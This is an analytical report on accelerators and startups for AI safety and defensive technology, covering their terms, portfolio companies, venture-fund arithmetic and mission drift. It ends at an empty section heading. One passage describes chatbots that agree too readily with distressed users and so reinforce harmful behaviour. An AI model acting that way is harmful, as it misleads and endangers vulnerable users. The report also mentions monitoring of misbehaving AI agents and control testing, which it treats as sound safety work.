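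ITPro reported that the 59 startups that had graduated had raised more than $730 million since taking part, an average of over $12 million each, though a few very large rounds could account for most of it. The organisers choose companies partly for their potential effect on the market, so many would probably have attracted investors without the program. Still, the total is some evidence that a company can raise large sums for defensive technology when its customers already have security budgets.

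The sponsors have commercial reasons to help as well. Nvidia offers members of its startup scheme lower prices on some of its hardware and software, and Microsoft gave def/acc companies credits for its cloud. Such sponsors have a commercial reason to prefer a startup that uses a lot of computing to one that makes better face masks, even if the masks would save more lives.

### Selection, results and the main terms

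Clifford offered to help people if the idea of building defensive technology "resonates" with them, and his announcement doesn't set out a safety test for applicants. Fifty Years wants participants to ask how they can align commercial demand with "a flourishing future", but its more detailed questions are whether an idea divides into milestones, how risky it is as a venture, whether there is a market, whether the costs make sense and whether it is ten times cheaper, better or faster than what exists. The AI track is also open to people working on something "far outside" its list of safety products, provided it would help create "an abundant AI future".

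Judging by what the organisers have published, both tracks encourage applicants to focus on safety more than they require it for entry. The organisers may be stricter in interviews, and Entrepreneurs First can ask about safety again when its investment committee meets. 5050 has no such second check, so a participant can finish its AI track and start any kind of company.

The published results are little help in judging either track. Fifty Years reports that 340 people have gone through 5050, that alumni have started 78 companies, and that 95% succeeded in raising a seed round. It was already using these figures to recruit for the autumn 2025 AI cohort, so they can't include that cohort's results. The alumni companies it names make things like cancer treatments, recyclable clothing and autonomous sailing ships. Fifty Years doesn't say whether the 95% covers all 78 companies or only those that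 tried to raise money, which could make a large difference.

ARIA's figures for the British cohorts have a similar problem, because they combine the AI safety track with everything else. ARIA quotes one AI researcher, David Hyland, who said that 5050 had changed how he thought about turning research into companies. It lists him as a researcher at Oxford, not as a founder. His comment suggests that his thinking changed, but it isn't yet evidence of a product. He may well start a company later, and a program that helps researchers decide whether to do so can be useful even to those who stay where they are.

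Clifford says the companies built at Entrepreneurs First are worth more than $16 billion in total, but he doesn't give a separate figure for def/acc. The def/acc cohort is small and started in 2024, so a separate figure would probably depend on one or two companies.

In the table, "not stated" marks details missing from the organisers' published descriptions or from ITPro's report on the CrowdStrike program.

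| | def/acc | 5050 AI track | Y Combinator | CrowdStrike, AWS and Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Organiser** | Clifford, at Entrepreneurs First | Fifty Years, with ARIA in Britain | Y Combinator | The three companies |
| **Admission** | Individuals; a very small number of existing teams | Researchers and engineers, with or without an idea | Ordinary admissions | Existing startups, worldwide |
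| **Money and terms** | Stipend; then, if selected, $125,000 for 8% and a $125,000 MFN SAFE | Free; no equity and no promised investment | $125,000 for 7% and a $375,000 MFN SAFE | Free; possible investment for one winner; any equity terms not stated |
| **Length** | 12 weeks, then 12 more if funded | 13 weeks (16 in its FAQ), part-time | About three months | Eight weeks |
| **Advisers** | Clifford; figures from government, technology and AI | AI researchers and founders; partners at Fifty Years | No separate group for the request | Security and technical experts |
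| **Role of safety in selection** | Theme; test not stated | Theme; test not stated | One request among many | Cybersecurity only; no AI safety mission |
| **Cohort size** | "Small"; number not stated | Not stated | No separate cohort | 35 in 2026 |
| **Published results** | Not stated separately | Not stated separately | No separate cohort to report on | 59 earlier graduates; over $730 million raised |
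| **Status** | One known cohort, autumn 2024 | Autumn 2025 cohort; another announced for March 2026 | Request only, no stream | Third year in 2026 |

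## Which founders and companies the tracks attract

Def/acc's organisers have said little about which companies it produced. Prince and Josh, two interns at Entrepreneurs First, wrote in *hacking away at p doom* that the cohort "created companies building defensive technologies", but they named none. Microsoft described the cohort's theme and also named no companies. On his website, Clifford lists nine companies that Entrepreneurs First has funded, including the healthcare-software firm Accurx, which dates from 2016, but he doesn't link any of them to def/acc.

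Rudolf Laine evidently had a place in a def/acc cohort. He gave a talk at a 2024 startup hackathon run by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, which introduced him as coming from the "upcoming def/acc cohort". He may not have finished the program or taken its investment.

Rudolf Laine worked on AI safety research before he co-founded Workshop Labs, according to his biography on the website of MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. He also co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, which warns that ordinary people could lose their bargaining power once AI can do their work. This concern is close to Clifford's question about how to preserve human agency. Laine now works at Thinking Machines Lab, which develops AI.

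Laine doesn't mention def/acc in the biography. Workshop Labs may well have grown out of the cohort, since Prince and Josh count it among the startups "explicitly focused on AI safety" and it sponsored an event they ran at Entrepreneurs First in 2025, though a sponsor hasn't necessarily taken the host's money. Either way, Laine was already working on safety when he joined the cohort, so the theme probably attracted him more than it changed his interests.

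### Defensive companies at Entrepreneurs First

Entrepreneurs First discloses more about its overall portfolio. At least five of its companies from about 2024 and 2025 fit the def/acc theme, although the term doesn't appear in the firm's profiles of them. Some may have come through Clifford's cohort and others through the firm's ordinary programs.

According to Entrepreneurs First, John Daley spent eight years as an executive at the data-analysis company Palantir and led a $200 million cybersecurity deal there. In 2024 he founded HelmGuard with Jack Miller, a machine-learning specialist who had researched AI security. On its demo-day website, Entrepreneurs First presented HelmGuard to investors as "the first cybersecurity superintelligence platform", with pilots at financial firms.

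By September 2026, when it raised $7.3 million, HelmGuard was selling governance, risk and compliance software that continuously gathers signs of risk from a company's own systems, according to SecurityWeek's *HelmGuard Raises $7.3 Million for Agentic GRC and Security*. The software also automates reviews of outside suppliers and monitors the behaviour of other AI agents, according to Coverager's *HelmGuard raises $7.3 million*. Its customers are in financial services, insurance, healthcare and industry.

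Mutable Tactics makes software that lets mixed fleets of military drones work together. Defence Online (2026) reports that Colin MacLeod, a former British Army officer, and Enrique Muñoz de Cote, a robotics specialist, founded it in August 2024. Investors in its $2.1 million funding round included a British government fund for national-security technology. The company won a Danish-Ukrainian competition for stopping hostile drones, but Entrepreneurs First's *Mutable Tactics* also lists surveillance, reconnaissance and navigation without GPS as uses. An army could use these to attack as well as to defend.

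MacLeod and Muñoz de Cote started Mutable Tactics a few weeks before def/acc's final entry date, and Clifford was accepting a few existing teams. The company was plausibly part of the cohort, but this is not confirmed.

Two of the other companies protect AI products from attackers. Romain Laurent founded Sefira AI in 2024 with Vincent Yuan, a former AI researcher at MIT. Laurent had started a university club for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and many of whose members worry about AI. According to Entrepreneurs First, the two founders took less than three months to build a demonstration with a dozen filters that protect generative AI applications. Parakeet Security does similar work for AI that speaks. It told investors that it had six pilots and $250,000 in potential sales.

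Alexis Carlier, who co-founded Asymmetric Security in 2025, has the clearest background in AI risk of these founders. He ran AI security programs at RAND, and Entrepreneurs First credits him with co-founding GovAI, an AI policy think tank. MATS puts him on GovAI's "founding team", and in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *AGI-Pilled Cyber Defense*, Carlier said only that he was on its early team. Investors' profiles of founders are partly promotional, which may explain the difference. Carlier's co-founder, Zainab Ali Majid, spent more than five years investigating security incidents for large companies.

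Asymmetric began by investigating business email compromise, in which criminals break into or imitate a company's email accounts, usually to steal money. It offered to do this for half what other firms charged, and insurers helped it reach customers. The work also gives Asymmetric data for improving its AI investigators. Carlier expects AI to become able to replace human remote workers, and he wants to use it for continuous deep investigations, which today require scarce and expensive experts. He said the company will still be valuable if he is wrong about AI, but much less so.

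He also argues that this work favours defence. People who specialise in investigating break-ins don't tend to become outstanding hackers, so an AI system trained to investigate may not become one either. This argument is more specific than calling a product "defensive", although the two skills won't necessarily be as separate in a model as they are in people.

Asymmetric has since said in a job advertisement, Asymmetric Security's *Founding Engineer* (2026), that it was building training scenarios and evaluations to improve AI developers' defensive abilities as well as its own. SecurityWeek reported that the company had raised $4.2 million. Carlier told the publication that theft of AI models was one of the most serious security risks facing the West. In the long term, the company wants to investigate attacks by foreign states, which may include attempts to steal AI models.

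Entrepreneurs First or the press names eight founders at these companies, but none of Parakeet's. Most of the eight came from security, military or technical jobs, and only Carlier had a career centred on the risks of advanced AI. If the five companies are typical, the firm's defensive founders know their customers' problems better than they know the academic debate about AI risk. That probably helps sales, and it fits a talent investor that looks for people with an edge in some industry.

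### Fifty Years' five requests

Clifford asked, for example, how to make a world with "millions or billions" of capable AI agents go well and how to prevent, detect or soften the next pandemic. He left founders to work out the products. Fifty Years went further, giving each of its five startup ideas a possible product and most of them a way to charge for it.

Companies increasingly want several AI agents to work together, which makes it hard for people to follow what the agents are doing. Fifty Years wants a startup that monitors these groups, manages the information that passes between agents and controls their computing costs. It suggests starting with one model that attacks, another that defends and a third that judges the result. The startup could then train models to behave more safely without making them refuse harmless requests. Because the product would also make agents ready for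 commercial use, it might speed up their spread.

**Interpretability tools.** Fifty Years wants a company to find patterns in a model's internal calculations that a person can understand, estimate which ones produce a given answer, and adjust them. In 2024 Anthropic strengthened one such pattern in its model Claude, which then kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Banks, hospitals and defence organisations might pay for tools that make more useful adjustments. But customers who want to change a model's behaviour may not need to understand what caused it.

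Anyone who steals a trained model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Fifty Years asks for data-centre security that meets or exceeds the highest of RAND's five levels. A startup might begin by keeping the weights inside secure hardware and letting researchers send questions and receive answers through a controlled connection, while AI agents would monitor for suspicious activity.

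**Structured model access.** Outside researchers need to test AI developers' models, but the more access a developer gives them, the easier the model is to misuse or copy. The proposed company would keep the model in a protected environment and give most researchers only its written answers. Vetted researchers could see more, such as the scores the model gives to possible next words. Limits on the number of questions, hidden marks in the answers and small random changes would make it harder to train a copy. Several developers could share the cost.

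A chatbot that agrees too readily with a distressed person may reinforce harmful behaviour. Fifty Years suggests a company that runs mental-health evaluations, testing models in long, realistic conversations before and after release. Human raters and software would look for excessive agreement, unjustified clinical claims and failures to refer someone to professional help. The company could sell the tests and advice on fixing the problems.

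AI developers would be obvious customers for the last three, so Fifty Years' ideas suit founders who already know such companies, while Clifford's questions leave more room for someone from public health or the civil service. Fifty Years' narrower list is also easier to use, because a researcher with no business experience could start on one of its first steps the next day but would need much longer to turn "human agency" into something to sell.

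### What people propose in a weekend

Hackathons, where teams build something in a day or two, also show which ideas are circulating. Apart Research held one over a weekend in 2024, before def/acc's cohort started, and asked participants to propose useful for-profit AI safety companies. It drew 101 sign-ups and 11 final entries, each a four-page report on a problem, a proposed solution and its risks. Reviewers scored the entries, and Apart adjusted the scores for how harsh each reviewer was.

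Apart described six entries and kept two others private at their creators' request. Dark Forest would verify that people had made a piece of online content. Another team proposed cryptographic identities for AI models, so investigators could trace an output to the system that produced it. Simulation Operators would supply training scenarios and human feedback for robots. ÆLIGN would control how agents communicate, and WELMA would build environments for testing them.

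The sixth, AI Safety Collective, would let AI companies offer rewards for solutions to safety problems. Its creators planned to start with non-catastrophic risks, because these would attract more participants, and move to complex problems later.

The reviewers mostly raised practical problems with customers and cooperation that better code wouldn't fix. Esben Kran, Apart's co-director, wondered whether attackers could forge the AI identities, and pointed out that both AI providers and the platforms that receive their outputs would have to join. He thought a robotics company might prefer to train its robots in-house. Another reviewer, who had launched a similar rewards site two years earlier, warned that such a site soon runs out of rewards to list because the AI safety community is small.

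Apart's sample is small, and only people interested in AI safety startups were likely to sign up. Those with a serious idea had a reason to keep it private. The entries are from 2024, when companies used AI agents much less than they do now, but they still show that people were proposing to supervise agents before Fifty Years requested it.

Prince and Josh ran a more selective event in 2025 with the AI safety training organisation BlueDot Impact. They received over 160 registrations for about 30 places and interviewed the most promising applicants to find potential founders. A dozen teams had about 12 hours to build something that contributed to AI safety or security and could grow into the kind of large company venture investors want. The examples in Entrepreneurs First's *AI Security Hackathon* included detectors for AI-generated voice fraud, kits for attacking one's own models to find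 weaknesses, and tools that restrict an agent to part of a computer.

The interns said they organised this event largely without asking permission, and BlueDot provided most of the money, though Clifford gave the opening talk. The event therefore doesn't prove that Entrepreneurs First had kept def/acc's mission going. It seems more likely that the firm was willing to host safety work when someone inside pushed for it than that it had made safety part of its routine.

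Prince and Josh justify the growth requirement with a formula, impact = magnitude × direction. They think people in AI safety concentrate on choosing a good direction and neglect magnitude, which startups can supply because investors give them more money than donors would. The main objection to their view is that, by the same formula, growth makes the harm larger if a company's direction turns negative. They admit that keeping the direction positive is "tough" and cite several existing safety startups as encouragement, but the existence of those startups is weak evidence that they will stay positive.

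### The harms they address

For each harm, the table lists what the two tracks requested and which of the five Entrepreneurs First companies and six projects described by Apart mainly address it. It includes two harms the organisers raised that don't fit the usual categories of AI risk: military attack and damage to users' mental health. AI Safety Collective could cover almost any of the AI risks, so it has no row of its own.

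| Harm | Who asked for work on it | Entrepreneurs First companies | Apart projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyberattack** | Clifford | Asymmetric Security, HelmGuard, Parakeet Security, Sefira AI | None |
| **Misbehaving AI agents** | Clifford, Fifty Years | HelmGuard | ÆLIGN, WELMA, Simulation Operators, AI identities |
| **Opaque models** | Fifty Years | None | None |
| **Theft of model weights** | Fifty Years | Asymmetric Security, as a future aim | None |
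| **False content** | Clifford | None | Dark Forest |
| **Pandemics** | Clifford | None | None |
| **Loss of human agency** | Clifford | None | None |
| **Military attack** | Clifford | Mutable Tactics | None |
| **Harm to users' mental health** | Fifty Years | None | None |

The companies tend to work on cyberattack protection, which businesses already employ people to buy, while the hackathon projects tend to focus on AI agents. That difference makes sense because a weekend team doesn't need a customer, but a company raising money will soon need one.

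The empty cells are weaker evidence because both groups are small and def/acc may have funded companies that would fill some of them. Laine's writing suggests that at least one participant cared about human agency. Other companies work on harms missing here. Resemble AI, from Snowflake's accelerator, works on false content, and Apart and the two interns both mention Goodfire, an interpretability startup.

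### Similar companies without a safety track

Companies like HelmGuard aren't rare in programs without the label, which suggests that the label doesn't matter a great deal. In *Meet our Winter '26 Accelerator Cohort*, Grife (2026) introduced 16 companies at Startmate, an accelerator for Australia and New Zealand, and began with the guardrails some of them were building for AI agents. She presented the guardrails as a business opportunity and didn't mention a safety track.

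Coco, one of the 16, sits between an agent and the system it is trying to change. For example, it can block an agent's payment while a fraud alert is active. According to Startmate, many existing tools only check whether the agent has permission and record what it did. The founders, Nguyen Nguyen and Khoa Pham, ran into the problem while building agents themselves. Coco would be a reasonable answer to Fifty Years' request for agent oversight, though nothing suggests its founders were responding to it.

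SecurityBreak, in the same cohort, detects and investigates attacks on AI systems. Its founder, Thomas Roccia, has more than 15 years' experience in cybersecurity, including at Microsoft and McAfee, a background much like those of several Entrepreneurs First founders. The other companies in the cohort include one that reminds salon customers to rebook and two that build rockets. Only two of the 16 companies are close matches, but they show that a general accelerator can attract this work without asking for it.

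Some founders outside labelled programs are also interested in AI safety. Overmind, a London startup that monitors AI agents in live use and intervenes when they go off course, advertises jobs on the website of Antler, a general early-stage investor. Its chief executive, Tyler Edwards, is a former British intelligence officer with three AI safety publications, according to Overmind's *Founding Engineer*. Overmind also trains agents to perform better and plans to sell to regulated industries, according to Tech.eu's *Overmind launches with £2M in seed funding* (2026). Its product and target customers would be hard to tell from those of a company that a safety track had recruited.

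By 2026, a safety track probably added little to the supply of companies that monitor agents or secure AI applications. Def/acc may have added more in 2024, when fewer businesses were asking for such products. A safety label would be more valuable now if it brought in founders working on pandemics, model theft or human agency, where demand is less obvious. A full list of def/acc's companies would show whether Clifford's wider questions changed what people built or whether most founders chose cybersecurity anyway.

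The label may do more to change who considers founding a company. Mustafa Yasir, who worked on AI for cyber defence at the Alan Turing Institute and created Dark Forest, arrived at Apart's hackathon knowing little about how a startup could help. He said the event "completely changed" his idea of what working on AI safety meant. He is one enthusiastic participant, quoted by the organiser, but the effect is believable. Unlike an engineer who already wants to start a company, a safety researcher might consider it only because a safety track exists.

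A safety label can also put people off. Prince and Josh called their event an AI "security" hackathon because they thought the word would appeal more widely than "safety". If they were right, programs that want more applicants have a reason to focus more on the part of the field that overlaps with ordinary computer security, where the market is already busiest.

### The work that is missing

None of the companies or projects here works mainly on theory, such as a mathematical account of when people could trust a system more capable than themselves, on public-interest research that anyone could use for free, or on laws and international agreements. Such work can be important even if it never attracts customers.

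The absence of theoretical and policy work shows very little about the field, because the programs look for companies. Prince and Josh rejected ideas that couldn't attract venture investment, and Apart asked only for businesses. A researcher with a proof or a proposal for a treaty had little reason to apply to either event and would more likely go to a university, think tank or grant-maker. Carlier worked on policy at GovAI before he founded a company, and MATS still lists policy and forecasting as Laine's areas of focus.

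Companies can support some of this work indirectly. Fifty Years wants its agent-oversight company to pay for new research, and its structured-access company would let outside researchers study models they otherwise couldn't reach. But a company can keep its findings secret if they give it an advantage, and it can stop paying for research when money is short.

A successful track could also draw people away from the missing work. Prince and Josh would reply that existing safety organisations can't grow fast enough to employ everyone who wants to join them, so new companies mostly take people who would otherwise not find work in the field. That is plausible for a newly trained engineer but less convincing for someone with Carlier's experience, who could probably have stayed in AI policy.

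## How investors' choices shape a company's mission

A researcher could join Entrepreneurs First to make AI safer and leave with a company that protects banks from fraud, without anyone telling her to give up on safety. Staff and investors would ask reasonable questions about her skills, customers and market size, and she would change her plans a little each time she lacked a good answer.

Four participants have written about ordinary Entrepreneurs First cohorts between 2019 and 2024. None describes def/acc, and the firm has since changed some of its terms. But Clifford kept the firm's usual stages, so the accounts are a reasonable guide to what his founders went through. All four speak well of the experience, though none built a lasting company at the firm, which may affect what they noticed.

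### What each stage rewards

Entrepreneurs First looks for ambition and "founder aptitude", which includes a record of leading others and of responding to problems by building something. It doesn't assess applicants' ideas. A member of a 2024 cohort wrote in *Reflecting on my time at Entrepreneur First* that the interviews were manageable for people who could sell themselves, and that a good personal narrative was crucial. Castillo (2023), in *My Experience at Entrepreneur First*, recalls that he rambled through some of his answers but interested his interviewers with the story of how he got more than 100,000 people to play a game he had launched. A safety researcher can do well at this stage because preventing a catastrophe is an ambitious goal, but an equally driven person who has never thought about safety can do well too.

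The researcher then has about eight weeks to find a cofounder. One London participant, in *Entrepreneur First London* (2019), recalls about 45 one-to-one coffees in 15 working days and two partnerships that nearly worked. In one, both people could build a product but neither wanted to sell it. In the other, they couldn't agree on a problem worth solving. Castillo's Berlin cohort of roughly 50 people formed 49 teams because many people split up and tried again, and about half of the participants had no team at the end. This process favors problems that two people can agree on within weeks. If only one of them cares about safety, it is easy to give up in a compromise.

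The biggest difference between def/acc and an ordinary cohort may have been that founders could expect more of their potential partners to share the aim of building defensive technology, because they had all applied to a program for it. Clifford didn't list this among the differences.

Founders also test their ideas on potential customers and report to staff every week. Staff encourage them to drop weak ideas fast, and *Entrepreneur First London* describes teams that spent weeks improving their slides when they should have been calling more customers. Castillo's program also pushed teams to aim for a big market and to have some defence against competitors. He found that staff graded the weekly meetings, which gave founders a reason to pitch instead of raising difficult questions. For a safety founder, the most difficult question may be whether the product reduces any risk, and a graded meeting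 about the business is a poor place to raise it. Customers who don't yet feel a danger may also ignore a product that would reduce it, so a safety founder who drops ideas quickly may drop a useful one.

After 12 weeks the investment committee looks for traction, meaning evidence that people will buy. In The Next Web's *My failed startup* (2020), a founder from a 2019 London cohort ranks customers who have already given their card details as the most impressive evidence, followed by a contract for a paid trial, a contract for an unpaid trial, and a non-binding letter of intent. He and his cofounder wanted to let companies train AI on hospital records without the records leaving the hospital. After more than a hundred video calls they had letters of intent and signed project proposals from American hospitals, and the committee agreed to invest, as it did for about 30% of the cohort. The hospitals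 liked the idea, but when they realised they would have to commit resources of their own, every one of these leads fell through.

Seed investors reward revenue and speed. Entrepreneurs First says its best founders have "hundreds of thousands" in revenue by demo day. Alice Bentinck, the firm's chief executive, says many of its companies now raise $2–3 million in three or four days (Lewin, 2026, *Entrepreneurs First crowned a unicorn following $200m fundraise*). Investors who decide that quickly can check a team's sales, but probably not a technical claim that its product makes AI safer.

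Investors' preferences about location can also affect a company's mission. Clifford let def/acc teams choose whether to go to San Francisco. By March 2026 all the firm's companies were incorporating in the United States, and the firm expected them to build from San Francisco, according to Venture Capital Access Online's *Entrepreneurs First Raises $200m of Fresh Capital* (2026). Bentinck told Lewin that American customers move "in hours and days, not weeks and months", and that this sets a company's pace. The move suits a startup that sells to the AI developers there, but one whose natural first customer is a British health agency would be moving away from its buyer and competing for funding with companies whose buyers decide sooner.

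### Why a small success hardly counts

The founder featured in The Next Web had learned that venture investors want a company that could be worth a billion dollars. After dozens of discussions, he and his partner returned to the idea he had arrived with because no other seemed big enough.

Suppose a fund invests $25 million by putting $250,000 into each of 100 companies for an 8% stake, and wants $75 million back. Companies that grow will issue more shares. If new investors take 20% in each of three later rounds, the fund's stake in a company shrinks to 8% × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 4%.

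If somebody then buys one of the companies for $50 million, the fund receives $2 million. That is eight times what it invested, and the founders may be rich, but it would take 38 such sales to reach the $75 million the fund needs. If somebody buys a company for $1 billion, the fund receives $40 million, so two such sales are enough even if the other 98 companies return nothing.

The same arithmetic applies when the fund chooses what to back. A 1% chance of the billion-dollar sale is worth $400,000 to it on average, and so is a 20% chance of the $50 million sale. To be worth as much to the fund, a useful company in a small market therefore has to be 20 times as likely to succeed as one that could sell for a billion dollars. Hardly any young company has a 20% chance of success. The founder in The Next Web estimated that even a startup that has raised a seed round has about a 3% chance of any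 successful exit.

Real funds also charge fees, invest more in their best companies, and often have a right to get their money back first, but these details don't change the overall pattern, only the numbers. A founder has one company instead of a hundred, so she might sensibly prefer a good chance of building something modest and useful, even though the people advising her do better if she takes bigger risks.

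Entrepreneurs First may be more patient than this fund. Bentinck told Lewin that the firm hadn't yet begun to sell its holdings, and that it hoped eventually to invest from an "evergreen" vehicle, which has no fixed date for returning investors' money. Such a vehicle would help a defensive company that takes 15 years to become large much more than it would help one that stays small.

### When commercial promise and safety conflict

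When investors choose companies for their commercial promise, the effect on safety depends on whether the companies that look most profitable also tend to be the ones that reduce risk.

Suppose someone could score every applicant on commercial promise and on safety value, and that the two scores jointly follow a normal distribution. If a fund takes the top 5% on commercial promise alone, its companies will average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean on commercial promise. Their average safety value, measured in standard deviations from the mean, will be 2.06 times the correlation between the two scores.

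Five per cent is a realistic share. In *It's not you, it's me* (2023), an investor at the venture firm Blackbird describes meeting 100 founding teams in a year, taking 15 to the investment committee and investing in five. The correlations in the table are invented. The last column shows what happens if the fund first rejects the half of applicants with the lower safety scores, then accepts the most commercially promising tenth of the rest, which is still 5% of all applicants.

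| Correlation between commercial promise and safety value | Average safety value, choosing on commercial promise alone | Average safety value, with a safety cut first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.62 | +1.02 |
| 0 | 0 | +0.80 |
| −0.2 | −0.41 | +0.68 |

If safety and commercial promise are positively correlated, investors who care only about money still choose safer companies than average. If the two are uncorrelated, the companies they choose are about as safe as a random selection. If the correlation is slightly negative, they choose less safe companies than average, and an early safety cut does the most good. The cut also lowers the chosen companies' average commercial promise, from 2.06 to 1.75 standard deviations if the scores are uncorrelated.

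The cut also requires a selector who can recognise safety value. If the selector's judgements correlated at only 0.5 with true safety value, the +0.80 in the middle row would fall to +0.40.

Nobody seems to have measured the correlation between companies' commercial value and their safety value, and it probably varies by field. It could well be positive for computer security, where a product that stops attacks is easier to sell, and negative for protections that mostly benefit people who don't pay for them. Safety value may also be spread far more unevenly than a bell curve. If two or three companies in a thousand matter enormously, the average is a poor guide to whether a fund will find them.

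### Andon Labs' change of plan

Screening companies at admission can't guarantee much about those that later change their product, as most do. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, went through Y Combinator's ordinary program in winter 2024. In *AI Safety as a YC Startup*, co-founder Lukas Petersson says that he got in straight from college and that the first idea, which he doesn't describe, didn't work out. Three weeks after the pivot, the company was working on something new that already brought in revenue, which eventually made it easy to raise money.

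The company still had no definite product, but it had found a customer it liked and could build things for, largely through introductions from people in AI safety. A second big customer came through the Y Combinator community. Petersson's customers were mostly researchers, a small group, and he found that potential competitors shared information freely because they wanted the same thing for the world.

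Investors presumably liked Andon Labs' revenue and would have liked it just as much if it had come from advertising software. The company could please them while staying in AI safety because the people who introduced it to customers knew some who wanted safety work. A safety track might protect a company's mission better by finding it a first buyer than by advising it on its values. One founder's account of his own success is weak evidence for this, but the hospital-records startup shows what a team without such a buyer can go through.

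Y Combinator's current profile of the company, *Andon Labs*, describes a bolder plan: launching and running "autonomous organizations", businesses that AI systems operate without people supervising each decision, starting with a vending machine at Anthropic's office. The company says it uses them to test ways of controlling AI outside the laboratory. People who think such businesses are coming anyway could see this as the same mission in a more realistic setting, while those who think the company is helping to bring them about could call it mission drift, a gradual move away from a company's original purpose.

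A change of product can reflect either learning or mission drift. Founders who discover that their warning system misses most attacks, and build a different one, have learned something and kept their purpose. Abandoning a working system because a bank will pay more for customer analytics is drift. It helps to ask what the founders learned and whether the new product protects the same people from the same harm. These questions are much easier to answer if the founders wrote down their purpose before they raised money.

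Many real cases are mixed. When the hospitals lost interest, the founders described in The Next Web decided to sell their software to drug companies, which could use it with hospitals they already worked with. Patients' records would still have stayed where they were, so the new plan would also have protected privacy. But the original plan gave hospitals a share of the revenue, while the new one left the arrangements to the drug companies. The drug companies' reaction suggested only that privacy wasn't among their three most pressing problems, and neither change showed that it mattered less than the founders had thought.

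Petersson thinks founders should accept some risk of drift. He summarises his view as impact = magnitude × direction, the formula that the two Entrepreneurs First interns later used. He admits that growth can spoil a company's direction, because a fast-growing company can't easily hire only people who share its aims and has to give votes to investors who put profit first. But he calls concentrating on direction alone "the easy way out", a way of feeling safe about one's work while achieving little. He believes the people who did the most good put magnitude first, though he says he is no expert and calls this belief an "uninformed intuition".

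Some invented numbers show how far the formula supports Petersson's advice. Suppose a safety company does one unit of good if it stays small. If it grows, it does ten units of good, or ten units of harm if its direction reverses. Growth then does more good on average as long as the chance of a reversal is below 45%. If the worst outcome is instead that the company becomes irrelevant and does no good or harm, growth is better as long as the chance of that is below 90%. So his advice seems right for a company that, if it fails, will probably end up selling something harmless.

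His argument is weaker if the companies that drift also grow the most. In the example above, with a 30% chance of reversal, growth produces four units of good on average. If a company that abandons safety grows three times as large as one that doesn't, the average becomes two units of harm. Where safety and profit conflict, investors who reward size above all make this combination of drift and greater growth more likely.

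### Evidence from microfinance

Safety startups are too new and too few for good statistics on mission drift. Microfinance, which offers small loans and other financial services to people without access to banks, has a longer record. Nonprofits run most of it, but some have become companies with shareholders.

*From NGOs to banks*, by D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues, studied 66 lenders that made this change. It used an event study, which estimates an event's effect by comparing results before and after it. The lenders' income from interest and fees, as a share of their loans, fell by 3.9 percentage points because of the change, which suggests that borrowers got cheaper credit. Operating costs fell by 1.1 points. But the average loan rose from $566 to $1,368, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Researchers often treat larger loans as a sign of drift, since richer customers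 tend to borrow more and a lender can earn more from each of them.

Roy Mersland, one of the researchers, told the magazine that the lenders may have moved on to wealthier customers, or may have had more money to lend and given the same customers loans that suited them better. Loan size alone can't show which happened. *From NGOs to Banks* (2017), the published version, also reports that return on shareholders' money rose in the medium to long run, and interprets this as a sign that the lenders had become more attentive to shareholders.

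Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance Mission Drift?*, had looked for drift across the whole industry, using 11 years of data on lenders in many countries. They found no general rise in average loan size or shift from group loans to individual ones. The two results are compatible if most of the industry stayed the same while lenders that took on shareholders changed. In that case, new owners matter more than charging customers does.

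Converted lenders also added borrowers faster. Women's World Banking, a nonprofit, compared 27 of them with 25 lenders that hadn't converted. MicroCapital reports that over five years, active borrowers grew by an average of 30% a year at the converted lenders and 15% at the others. At those rates, the number of borrowers would almost quadruple at the converted lenders and double at the others. Lenders that were already growing fast may have been more likely to convert, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the change of ownership.

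These results give Petersson some support, since the converted lenders grew a great deal and may not have drifted at all. But drift in safety startups could easily be faster and harder to see. A microfinance lender still makes loans after it converts, and its borrowers can go elsewhere if it treats them badly. A software startup can replace its whole product in three weeks, and the people its old product would have protected may never know.

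### What protections can and can't prevent

Founders can try to protect their purpose by making the company a public benefit corporation, whose directors have a legal duty to consider a stated purpose and the people the company affects, alongside investors' returns. This legal form is different from "B Corp" status, which is a voluntary certification from a private organisation. It makes it easier for directors to turn down a profitable but harmful contract, and investors know in advance that they might. But the directors still decide how much weight to give the purpose, and they can abandon a safety product that is losing money while honestly believing they have struck the right balance. The wording of the purpose also matters, because one as vague as "beneficial AI" would permit almost any product.

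Founder control is stronger while it lasts. In the fund example, the founders own 92% after the fund invests, and the three rounds that cut the fund's share to 4% cut theirs to 47%. With one vote per share, they would no longer have a majority. They can delay this by raising less money or by keeping shares with extra votes, but neither helps if the founders themselves change their minds. The hospital-records company ended because one of its two founders lost interest in the idea after months of failed sales, which required no investor vote. Control also leaves founders free to persist with a product that doesn't work, when an outside director might have made them face the evidence.

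Investors who care about safety can be patient and introduce a company to suitable customers, which seems to be how Andon Labs benefited most from people who shared its aims. But their money doesn't buy much power. At the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund's usual terms, $100,000 buys about 1% of a company, while seed investors who want a billion-dollar sale may soon own 20 times as much. Some safety-minded investors also have their own backers, who expect a return.

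Such investors need to judge which founders will keep to their mission, and they may be bad at it. Research described in the journal OBHDP, based on crowdfunding data and two experiments, found that funders consider women who run social ventures more committed to the mission than men and less likely to drift from it. This doesn't show that women actually drift less. A founder's past decisions, such as turning down a lucrative customer, would probably be a better guide than her sex or how sincerely she speaks.

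Companies can also protect a mission by how they organise their work. Cornforth (2014), in *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises*, distinguishes between keeping commercial and social activities in separate parts of an organisation and integrating them, for example by careful hiring and training. A safety startup could sell ordinary security software and use the profits to fund a separate research team. That keeps customers from deciding what the researchers study, but managers who need to save money can close the team without losing sales. The safety work is harder to cut if the product itself provides the protection. However, integration works only when customers want the safety feature, and it gives them more influence over how that feature develops.

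A sale can undo all of these arrangements. The buyer may keep the engineers and drop the product, or use it only for its own systems. Founders with enough votes can refuse to sell, and they can ask a buyer for promises about the product's future. But the fund has been waiting for a sale, and the founders, probably after years of low pay, might be turning down hundreds of millions of dollars for their own shares.

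## Who pays for safety products

Even if founders keep control of their company, its customers will have a large say in what it does. Suppose a startup has software that detects when an AI agent behaves oddly. A bank would want it to stop agents leaking account details. An AI developer might want records of the odd behaviour to help train it out of the next model. A government might want to know whether a foreign state was responsible, and an insurer would want a score to help set prices. A young company can't afford to build all four versions, so its first large customer will probably decide which one it builds.

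### Businesses that use AI agents

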